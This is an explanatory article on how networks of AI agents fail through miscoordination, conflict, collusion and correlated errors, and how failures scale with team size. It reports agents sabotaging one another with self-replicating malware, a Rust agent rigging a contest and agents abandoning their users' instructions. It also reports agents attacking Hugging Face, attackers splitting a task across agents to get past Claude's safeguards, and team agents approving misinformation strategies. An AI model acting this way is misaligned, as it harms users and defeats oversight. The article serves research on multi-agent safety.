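# Robustness of Large AI Agent Networks to Exploitation and Coordination Failure

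## What is a network of AI agents, and when is it robust?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that plans a task, acts through tools such as a web browser or a code editor, observes the results and plans again. It acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. Agents that affect one another through messages, markets or shared resources form an agent network. A network can fail even when each of its agents would do well alone, and outsiders can exploit the trust between agents. Researchers who study robustness therefore examine how well a network keeps working as it grows, as some agents break down and as attackers join.

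An agent differs from ordinary automation because it acts and observes in a loop. Anthropic's definition, which appears in The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1*, requires an agent to take "ground truth" from its environment at each step, such as the output of code it has just run. A program that follows a fixed script does not qualify. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in their survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that the boundary is blurred. They use the word "agent" for the more autonomous and goal-directed systems, without defining it more precisely.

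### A purchase between three firms

Suppose a woman asks her agent to buy running shoes for less than $100. Her agent, run by one firm, asks a shop's agent, run by a second firm, about sizes and prices. Once the two agree, a payment agent from a third firm checks that the buyer has authorised the sum and releases the money. The buyer wants a low price, the shop wants a good margin and the payment firm wants few disputes. No firm can inspect the other two agents or change their instructions.

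Parts of this arrangement existed by late 2026. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched a wallet for purchases through ChatGPT, that Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, and that Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse, from its retail site. Each company set the rules for its own part of the network. In other networks, one firm may control every agent, several firms may agree on common rules, or nobody may be in charge.

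A system can have several agents without having the problem of the three firms. A coding tool may divide its work between a planner, an executor and a reviewer, but all three serve one goal. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue that such a system is not a society. By their definition, a society has four properties: each agent pursues its own objective, common rules bind the agents, the agents make their own decisions, and a large population interacts over a long time. They argue that no existing system has all four. Their definition is deliberately strict and excludes agents that meet on the open internet with no shared protocol and no way to settle a dispute. Because those agents can still harm one another, the broader term "agent network" is more useful for questions of robustness.

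### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to act together. In one of the survey's own experiments, two language models had to make way for an emergency vehicle. The experimenters had trained one on American rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Both were variants of GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and the training itself created the clash, so the result shows how miscoordination can happen but not how common it is. The shoe purchase could fail in the same way if one agent wrote dates with the day first and the other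 with the month first.

When agents' goals differ but overlap, the survey defines conflict broadly, as any outcome for which there is an alternative that would make at least one agent better off and none worse off. War and overfishing both fit this definition. In GovSim, a 2024 test described in the survey, 15 language models managed simulated fisheries, pastures and pollution, and the best of them kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of runs. The problem persists in newer models. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, August 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which agents shared a codebase but had orders to convert it to different programming languages. They tried to shut one another down, and some escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware.

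Collusion is cooperation that should not happen. German petrol stations began widely adopting adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017. According to a study that Hammond and colleagues cite, margins then rose at motorists' expense, by 28% where two stations competed and by 9% across all markets with more than one station. The study's evidence for collusion is this rise in margins, and nobody had to instruct the algorithms to collude.

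Miscoordination and conflict are both coordination failures because they leave the group worse off than it could have been. Collusion, by contrast, may serve the colluding agents well, while outsiders or whoever set the rules bear the loss. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as agents get better at communicating and predicting one another, whereas conflict and collusion come from incentives and could get worse as agents become more capable. Anderson adds that the remedies work against each other, because training agents to cooperate may make them defer to a group that is wrong, and training them to compete may teach them to exploit their partners.

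The survey also names seven risk factors, conditions that can lead to any of these failures. Information asymmetries leave one agent without facts that another has and may be hiding. Network effects let a small change in one agent or connection alter the behaviour of the whole network. Selection pressures from training and users' choices favour traits that nobody wanted. Destabilising dynamics arise when agents adapt to one another and set off feedback loops. A lack of commitment and trust prevents deals that would benefit both sides. Emergent agency occurs when a group develops goals or abilities that no member has. Multi-agent security covers weaknesses that exist only because agents interact.

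In February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, a summary of the survey it had published, said that most of these dynamics were expected but had not yet emerged. Eighteen months later Anderson, who works for the same foundation, cited three incidents, including an attack on the company Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that had coordinated through channels nobody meant them to use.

### Games and graphs

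The standard model of conflict is the prisoner's dilemma. The buyer's agent and the shop's agent each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to deal honestly (cooperate) or cheat (defect). The shop can cheat by sending inferior shoes, and the buyer can cheat by filing a false refund claim. In each cell below, the buyer's payoff comes first.

| | Shop cooperates | Shop defects |
|---|---|---|
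| **Buyer cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Buyer defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cheating earns the buyer 5 instead of 3 if the shop is honest, and 1 instead of 0 if the shop is dishonest. The same holds for the shop, so two agents that care only about their own payoff both defect and get 1 each, even though they would get 3 each if both were honest. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone.

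A mechanism is a rule or institution that changes the payoff from an action. Suppose the payment agent takes a deposit from each side and keeps 3 points of a cheater's deposit. Cheating an honest partner now yields 2 instead of 5, and cheating another cheater yields −2 instead of 1. Honesty becomes the better choice in both cases. This works only if the payment agent can detect cheating and does not cheat itself.

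In driving, by contrast, everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right. Fines for selfishness would not help two drivers who follow different conventions in good faith. They need a common convention, or a way to announce one in time.

Unlike people, two software agents may run on the same model and reason almost identically. Hammond and colleagues note that some decision theorists think such an agent should cooperate even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because it can expect its near-copy to choose as it does. Other theorists reject this inference. Even if it is right, it is little help to the three firms, whose agents may have nothing in common.

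Games describe a meeting between a few agents. A graph is needed to describe the pattern of meetings, with each agent as a node and each connection between two agents as a link. A node's degree is its number of links, and a hub is a node with a far higher degree than most others. If 1,000 buyers' agents and 50 shops' agents all settle through a single payment agent, that agent is a hub with degree 1,050. A buyer's agent that deals with five of the shops has degree 6, counting its link to the payment agent.

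The number of possible links grows faster than the number of agents. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, and 1,000 agents can form 499,500. People use few of the links available to them. Chopra, in *How to Build Internet-Scale Agents*, puts the human limit at about 150 meaningful relationships. He argues that agents have no such limit and will form much denser networks, in which millions could reach the same conclusion within milliseconds. This prediction probably understates the limits on agents, because a model can work directly only with the text that fits in its context window, and every exchange uses computation.

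Some hubs do not appear in a map of the messages between agents. Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of underlying models to power a large number of agents. Two agents that have never communicated may then make the same mistake at the same time, which is called a correlated failure. Anderson points out that a shared codebase or a popular website can have the same effect if something in it misleads every agent that reads it.

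### Robustness as a curve

Calling a network robust conveys very little unless one specifies what it is robust against, and how much of it. Let *P*(*n*, *f*, *h*) be the network's performance, for example the share of orders that arrive as agreed, where *n* is the number of agents, *f* the share that fail by accident and *h* the share that are hostile. Robustness is how little *P* falls as any of these three rises. Suppose one network completes 99% of orders when every agent is honest and 40% when 5% are hostile, while another of equal size completes 95% and 90%. A test with only honest agents would favor the first network, but the second is better for an open market, where some agents may be hostile. The choice of *P* also matters, because a network in which sellers' agents form a cartel can complete every order while customers overpay.

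How *P* changes with *n* depends on the design as much as on the agents. In *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026), changing one structural term reversed the effect of scale, even though the agents and their behavioural rule stayed the same. Agents also reacted differently to population size when a message gave the same ratio as a count rather than a percentage. If 3% of customers complain, for example, the number of complaints grows with the market while the percentage stays the same. Controlled probes of a few agents can reveal such dependence before anyone runs a large simulation, although the researchers concede that predicting exact thresholds would need a better model of how agents' memories turn over.

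Accident and attack need separate axes because a design can withstand one and not the other. Suppose 100 trading agents all settle through one payment agent. If one agent breaks down at random, there is a 100 in 101 chance that it is a trading agent, in which case the other 99 carry on. An attacker who can disable only one agent will choose the payment agent, which stops all trade.

Hostile members can also stay in the network and lie. Suppose five agents look up the price of a pair of shoes, which is $100, and the buyer's agent averages their answers. If one of the five crashes, the average of the remaining four is still $100. If one reports a price of $1,000,000, the average becomes $200,080. If the buyer's agent instead takes the median, the middle answer, the result stays at $100 even when two of the five lie. Three liars can change the median, and a single party can supply all three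 by posing as several participants (a Sybil attack). The median can also be wrong without any attacker, if three of the five run on the same faulty model. The buyer's protection therefore depends on how many of the agents are independent.

### How large the networks are today

The best-measured live network is probably Moltbook, a Reddit-style message board where agents post, comment and vote while their owners watch. It opened on January 28, 2026, and Meta confirmed in March that it had bought it. By then, the site claimed about 2.8 million registered agents, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'*. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counts only about 185,000 active agents, roughly one for every fifteen registrations, and *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective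 intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) finds 174,458 in public data from January to March. It is unclear how many of these acted on their own, because Lee and colleagues consider it hard to tell from public traces whether an agent or its owner was behind a given post. Hostile content appeared early, and *When Agents Talk* (2026) documents adversarial instructions in the site's mainstream communities, where agents encountered them during ordinary activity.

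Web traffic provides some evidence about shopping agents. HUMAN Security, a firm that protects websites, recorded about eight times as many agent requests in October 2026 as in August, according to Search Engine Journal's *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*. Meta's Muse made 59% of them, and Meta and OpenAI together made nearly 90%, which is the concentration on a few suppliers that Hammond and colleagues feared. Only 1.9% of requests reached a checkout or payment page, and those did not necessarily lead to a purchase. The figures cover one firm's clients and count page loads and searches, not agents. Most of this traffic also comes from agents reading shops' pages, not interacting with other agents. Cheq, which sells verification of shopping agents, claims a hundredfold increase, according to Angelo (2026) in *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead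 of holiday season*, but an increase that large is easy to reach from a tiny base.

Only a minority of companies use agents in a coordinated way. In a Deloitte survey of 501 executives, reported by Inc. Russia, about 15% described large-scale, coordinated use of several agents, another 43% were expanding their use, and 42% were testing a small number. IT Brew's *AI agents learned to talk big in 2026* (2026) refers more loosely to "thousands of agents in some organizations". The AI Village is a smaller, public experiment that Kozobarich followed as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. It has grown from four agents working two hours a day to 27 working eight.

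Simulated networks are much larger than deployed ones, so their sizes don't show how large deployed networks are. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes AgentSociety, a simulated city with more than 10,000 agents, and OASIS, a social media simulator that supports up to a million. OASIS can reach that number partly because some actions don't require a call to a language model and some agents are idle at any time.

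Forecasts are larger still. Gartner, a research firm, projected that 40% of enterprise applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025, according to Mint's *AI with hands*. McKinsey estimates that agents could steer $3 trillion to $5 trillion of global commerce in 2030, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Are Starting To Buy*. Merchants surveyed for PYMNTS's *The Agent Advantage* expect agents to complete 13% of digital sales within two years. None of the surveyed merchants that sell through their own site or app can yet consistently trace a visit from an AI tool to a completed sale.

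## Why can a network fail when each agent does its job?

Developers mostly test agents one at a time, but the results may not carry over to a network, because agents that are safe individually are often unsafe as a group. For example, if four family members each have an agent with a limit of $100 per purchase, and each agent spends $100 from a joint account that holds $300, they will overdraw the account even though every agent obeyed its limit.

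A group of agents can lack a protection that each member has. In 2025, according to Anderson, the hacking group GTG-1002 got an espionage campaign past Claude's safeguards by splitting it among agents so that each task looked harmless. A group can also have an ability that no member has, as when the agents that attacked Hugging Face used exploits that other agents had shared. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) adds that a system can work well even when parts of it behave badly. For example, the median price of the shoes stays correct when two of the five agents lie. The paper concludes that one has to judge effects at the level of the whole system.

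### Two agents that would each wait for approval

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) sets out the standard model, in which an agent can act at once, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off. The agent does not know the value *u* of its action, which may be negative. Waiting gives the human a chance to stop a harmful action, but the human may also block a useful one by mistake.

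Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, extend the model to several agents. They assume that the human approves an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*u*/β)), where a larger β means a more error-prone human. If the agent's belief about *u* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is willing to wait exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

An agent therefore defers to the human while it is unsure enough about the action. It stops once it is confident or thinks the human makes too many mistakes.

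In their main example, two agents each control one advertising campaign and answer to the same marketing manager. If only one campaign runs, the firm earns that campaign's profit, *u*₁ or *u*₂. If both run, they split the budget and the firm earns 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. With σ and β both equal to 1, the limit on μ is 0.5, so either agent would wait if it were alone. Each cell below gives the firm's expected profit, first by Agent 1's estimate and then by Agent 2's.

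| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 scraps its campaign** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If Agent 2 scraps its campaign, Agent 1 does better by waiting (0.49) than by launching (0.48). If Agent 2 waits, Agent 1 does better by launching (0.41 against 0.39). If Agent 1 launches, Agent 2 also does better by launching (0.10 against 0.03). The only equilibrium in the table is for both to launch, and both agents expect less from that than from both waiting.

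Both agents want the firm to profit, but they disagree about which campaign is good. If one agent waits, the manager may run only the other campaign. The result depends on the manager making mistakes. If the manager always picked the most profitable option, waiting could never do worse than launching.

A promise would not solve the problem either, because Agent 1 launches even when certain that Agent 2 will wait. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe a case where a promise would be enough. Two countries' cyber-defence agents each get 6 if both wait for approval and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each agent does best by copying the other, so a credible promise could keep both waiting.

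Corrigibility does compose when the values of the actions add up to *u*₁ + *u*₂. Each agent's action then changes the value of all the other's options by the same amount, and this holds for any number of agents. Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case "knife-edge". If running both campaigns adds a bonus of just 0.15, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign passes the limit of 0.5 and stops waiting. The term fits the guarantee better than the agents' behaviour, since an agent that expects 0.2 would still wait. The advertising result does not require estimates as close to the limit as 0.48. By the paper's formula, both agents launching remains an equilibrium if their estimates are anywhere between 0.3 and 0.5.

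The model has important limits. Its agents have a single overseer, fixed beliefs and no way to communicate, and the work includes no experiments with language models. Agrawal and colleagues expect the problem to be harder with several principals, as in the shoe purchase.

### Teams that behave worse than their members

Experiments with language models point to a more mundane cause, which is that concerns get lost when agents divide up the work. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks both to single agents and to teams of agents running on the same model, which was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 for the main results.

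In ten tasks modelled on US federal enforcement cases, a consultancy of managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails and wrote a business proposal. One task was to propose how a regional bank could raise its profits, based on a discriminatory lending case that cost Countrywide Financial $355 million. In the other two tasks, a software team built a news recommender that could gain views by promoting misinformation and an intensive care treatment policy that could save money by missing cases of sepsis.

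On average, the teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. For the consultancy, the ethics score measured how well a proposal followed the published principles that Anthropic trains Claude to follow. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7. This was partly because they refused more often and a refusal earned a perfect score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. A language model graded the proposals, so the researchers also had people rate 74 of them without knowing who had written them. These raters gave the single agents' proposals an average of 0.72 out of 1 and the teams' proposals 0.38.

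The transcripts suggest how this happened. A manager agent split up the task, and an agent assigned only the financial projections did not consider who might get hurt. Some agents with broader roles objected by email, but the other agents ignored them and then left them out of later emails. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent approved it without comment, even though it had written a more balanced algorithm. Shen and colleagues suspect that having a reviewer can make agents less careful, because each assumes that ethics is another agent's responsibility.

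Better training of the individual model sometimes fixes the team's behavior. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap on a scale from 0 to 1 shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. Claude Sonnet 4 had gaps as large as those of Opus 4.1, while two OpenAI models had no consistent gap. One of them, GPT-4.1, scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone. The study is good evidence that such a gap can occur, but it is weak evidence of how common the gap is now because all of these models are several versions old.

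### Failing at the same time

Correlated failures can bring down a network even when its agents communicate well. Let each of *n* agents fail on a given day with probability *p*. Let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. The average number of failures per day is *np* whatever the correlation, but the variance is

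*n*·*p*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

Each agent contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to this sum and has a covariance of ρ*p*(1 − *p*) with each of the *n* − 1 others.

If 100 agents each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day, one fails per day on average. If their failures are independent (ρ = 0), the variance in the number of daily failures is 0.99, and the chance of ten or more on the same day is about 1 in 13 million. If their failures are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), the variance is 99, and all 100 agents fail together on an average of one day in a hundred.

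A network whose agents all fail together may look safer in a trial than one whose agents fail independently, even though it is more dangerous. With independent agents, at least one fails on 63% of days, so the operator soon learns that failures happen. A 30-day trial of perfectly correlated agents has a 74% chance of passing without any failures.

Even a modest correlation between agents' failures removes most of the protection that comes from having many agents. If the correlation ρ is 0.1, the failure rate of 100 agents varies as much from day to day as that of about nine independent agents. Adding more agents barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent agents can never exceed 1/ρ, which is ten here.

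Agents that share a model and a prompt can make almost perfectly correlated choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started at the same time to build a computer game. Eighteen of them each created a branch, a separate line of work on the code, with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other means of coordinating. They wrote programs that polled the system 30 times a second. Frequent polling makes sense for a single agent, but it jams the system when every agent does it. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000.

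Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk to one another. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which ruined their rewards. This weakens the hope that near-copies will cooperate, since similar reasoning can just as easily lead them all to defect.

Whether similarity between agents does harm depends on the task. Identical agents would easily agree on which side of the road to drive on, but they get into trouble when they need to make different choices, such as picking branch names or times to use a shared system. Anthropic offers these cases as examples, not as estimates of how often such failures occur.

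### Orders that no group could carry out

Sometimes a network fails because the agents' principals gave them conflicting instructions. In the codebase conflict described earlier, the three agents were copies of the same model, and none knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose.

Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours, and sorted them by outcome: one agent locked the others out by force, all but one gave up, all three agreed to a truce, or the conflict remained unsettled. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

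The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was, because in some episodes one agent locked the others out before agreeing to a truce. A truce can also leave users without what they asked for. In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. The agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losing agents abandoned their users' instructions. Only the users could properly decide between their conflicting instructions, and in many of the truces the agents did ask for a human to intervene.

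### Does a mix of models help?

Using models from different companies can reduce a shared weakness, but it helps less when the models make the same errors, as they often do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

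Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all the rejections were mistakes, but applying to a firm that used a different model gave them little chance of a different result.

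The models in that study are now old, but newer models still share mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4%. Confidence may not reveal the shared mistakes either. In a small test of 46 questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models were confident in the wrong answers they shared.

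Such figures can exaggerate how alike models are, because even independent models may choose the same wrong answer if a question has one tempting wrong option. Tieman and Markou (2026, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*) corrected for this by checking how often other models chose the same wrong answer. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs of models still failed together more often than chance would predict.

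Tieman and Markou then looked for pairs of models that failed together less. They measured difference with a compression program, which saves more space on two texts combined if the texts share patterns. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, shared failure averaged 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 among the least similar, which is 48% lower. Shared failure barely varied with how similar the models' answers were in meaning (0.141 against 0.139). An operator may therefore do better to measure how models differ than to rely on their brands, although the study tested models answering questions, not agents using tools.

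Results from groups of agents are mixed. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) rotated different models through the roles in coding, hiring and peer-review teams, and the same failures persisted. For example, the coding teams still amplified particular security flaws, and the hiring panels still spread one hostile evaluator's bias. In the simulated markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), misleading information made the models fail together. Tracking error, which measures how far a result is from its benchmark, was five to seven times what random noise alone produced. Using more models from more providers did not remove the main cause.

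Other experiments are more encouraging. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), groups of eight agents using a mix of models scored 14 percentage points higher on a formal logic test than groups of eight using only the best single model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study in which a majority vote among three versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131, but also one in which mixing models brought less than half the gain expected if their errors were independent.

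Studies are also divided on whether mixing models makes a group's ideas more varied. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that it restored variety in groups where some members had more authority, though it tested only a few topics. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found no clear gain in variety late in a conversation, based on three runs with mixed models.

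Mixing models probably lowers ρ without bringing it near zero, but even a partial reduction helps. If it halves ρ from 0.2 to 0.1, the failure rate of 100 agents becomes as steady as that of nine independent agents instead of five. But no single company has much reason to mix models for this benefit. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* points out that each company wants the most capable model available, even if everyone would be safer with more variety.

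Differences in context may also help. Anthropic concedes that agents in real use will behave more differently from one another than those in its experiments, because they will have different backgrounds and "presumably, won't all be Claudes". Varied contexts would probably have prevented most of the clashes over branch names, since those agents started at the same time with nothing to tell them apart. They help less when all the agents read the same misleading source. Anderson therefore recommends monitoring a group of agents with a model from a different family. The evidence so far suggests that such a monitor would share fewer of the agents' blind spots, though still some.

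## How do coordination failures grow as agents are added?

The number of possible pairs among *n* agents, *n*(*n* − 1)/2, grows much faster than *n*, but it overstates how much coordination is needed when the work splits into independent parts. If 100 agents each translate a different manual, they form 4,950 possible pairs, but no two of them need to communicate. The count is a better guide when every part of the work depends on every other, as when 100 agents each write one piece of a program and any two pieces may conflict.

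Suppose that each agent writes one piece of a program, that any two pieces have an independent 1% chance of clashing, and that a single clash breaks the program. With 10 agents there are 45 pairs, and the program has a 64% chance of working (0.99^45). With 30 agents there are 435 pairs, and the chance falls to 1.3%. Now suppose instead that the pieces depend only on a common plan, and that each agent has an independent 1% chance of departing from it and breaking the program. With 30 agents, the program then has a 74% chance of working (0.99^30). The effect of adding agents therefore depends on how many pairs of pieces have to fit together directly.

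### Two to four agents on shared code

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tests whether two agents can add separate features to the same program. Its 652 tasks come from 12 open-source libraries. The two features in each task can coexist but usually require changes to overlapping code. Each agent works on its own copy and can message its partner at any time. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes and run the tests for both features.

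Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of the tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that built both features. The agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages, which reduced conflicting edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. In one case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use.

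Khatua and colleagues read 50 of the failed attempts to find the causes. In 42% of them, an agent clearly announced its plans, but its partner did not take them into account. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, or gave its partner no way to check. In the remaining 26%, agents failed to share information or answer questions. The setup caused part of the problem, because neither agent could see the other's copy of the code. A team that merged its work more often would probably catch some of these clashes earlier.

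In a smaller test on 46 tasks, the success rate was 68.6% with two agents, 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four, so each additional agent cut it by about a third. The rate would have fallen faster, to about 32% with three agents and 10% with four, if every pair of agents had to coordinate successfully and each pair failed independently. Three team sizes and 46 tasks are too few to establish a general law.

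The models in *CooperBench* date from 2025, and some newer ones are much better at another part of teamwork, pooling what each member knows. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. Facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents pointed to the right one. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of episodes, compared with 17–36% for the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so dividing the information made even the best groups less accurate.

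### How the structure of a team affects its errors

*CooperBench* had no manager and no reviewer. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) offers a simple model of what a reviewer can add. Suppose *n* agents each do a separate subtask and make an error with probability *p*, independently of one another. If a single error spoils the final result, the result fails with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

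If a central agent checks every subtask and catches a share *d* of the errors, the probability falls to

1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))^*n*.

If each agent has a 5% error rate, a team of 10 fails 40% of the time without a checker and 10% of the time with one that catches 80% of errors. A team of 100 fails 99% of the time without the checker and 63% with it. Checking lets a team grow larger before it becomes unreliable, but failure still becomes more likely as agents are added. The formula also assumes that the checker is equally good at catching every error. In practice, it may miss mistakes it would have made itself, for example because it runs on the same model as the agents.

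*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared team structures using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The study tested 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark, and gave single agents and teams the same computing budget. In the table below, a turn is one round of reasoning and response. Coordination errors include misread messages and conflicts over who does what.

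| Structure | How it works | Tasks solved | Turns per task | Coordination errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 7.2 | none |
| Independent | Agents work alone, and a final step joins their answers unchecked | 37.0% | 11.4 | 0% |
| Decentralised | Agents debate until they agree | 47.7% | 26.1 | 3.2% |
| Centralised | A lead agent assigns the work and checks it | 46.3% | 27.7 | 1.8% |
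| Hybrid | A lead agent, plus messages between the others | 45.2% | 44.3 | 12.4% |

On average, then, teams did no better than a single agent, but results varied widely between tasks. In financial analysis, centralised teams scored 81% higher than single agents because one agent could read company filings while others followed the news or studied operations. In a planning task in the game Minecraft, every team structure did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. For example, a single agent can craft a wall in three steps in a fixed order, but a team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

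Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced. They can't be comparisons of failure rates, because single agents failed 53% of the tasks, so a team that failed every task would have failed only 1.9 times as often. For failed tasks, the paper puts the amplification at 1.1 to 1.3 times. Centralised checking still looks useful, but much less so than the larger figures suggest.

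A central agent can also spread errors. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tracked mistakes through teams of different shapes and found that they saturated teams with a hub quickly and built up more slowly in decentralised ones. In its model, an error spreads at first if

β·ρ(*A*) > δ,

where β is the rate at which an agent picks up the error from one contact, δ is the rate at which it corrects the error, and ρ(*A*) measures how connected the team is. If everyone talks to everyone, ρ(*A*) is *n* − 1. With a β of 1% per round and a δ of 10%, errors start to spread once such a team has 12 members. This result probably does not contradict that of Kim and colleagues, whose lead agents cross-checked the work they received. A hub that accepts a mistake instead passes it on to everyone.

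*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identifies 14 kinds of failure in three broad groups, which Kim and colleagues also use: poor specification of the task, misalignment between agents and failures of verification. Poor specification has little to do with team size, since a vague instruction can mislead a single agent as easily as a team. Misalignment requires at least two agents, and every additional channel between them is another place it can occur. The error counts in the table fit this pattern, since the hybrid teams had the most kinds of channel and by far the most coordination errors.

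Messages are also a cost in their own right. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns per task grew as

2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724.

The exponent would be about 1 if each agent added a fixed amount of work and about 2 if each pair of agents did. Under this formula, a team of 10 would need about 157 turns, 22 times as many as a single agent. This figure is an extrapolation, because the main experiments used at most four agents. In a smaller test of up to nine agents, teams running on Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven members, while centralised teams running on the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from having more than five. With a fixed budget, each additional agent leaves less computation for the others, so an operator willing to spend more on computation might benefit from a larger team.

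The study's best-supported finding is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, single agents solved 52%, and every team structure did 2% to 15% worse. If this threshold holds for newer models, fewer tasks will benefit from a team as single agents improve, unless people give teams harder tasks.

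### Swarms of 10 to 80 agents

Anthropic's experiments from August 2026 used newer models and larger groups. In one, swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each swarm shared a forum and a code repository. Agents submitted their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that take effect only when someone merges them into the main code.

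Agents merged a smaller share of pull requests as the swarms grew, and the drop was steep with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In swarms of 80, agents using these two models opened 876 and 980 pull requests but closed few of them. The changes often conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them.

Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because they hardly worked together. The typical agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files, so there was little to conflict with. Only agents running on Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, merged a high share of their changes while also working on a lot of shared code. This is progress on a failure that grows with swarm size, but Anthropic published the merge rates only as charts and has not tested swarms of more than 80 agents on this task.

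Anthropic told some swarms which teams to form and gave others a chief executive, but the results barely changed. All the games they built were bad, with confusing interfaces and a speed that did not suit human players. A high merge rate is therefore a sign that agents avoided interfering with one another's work, but not that the work was good.

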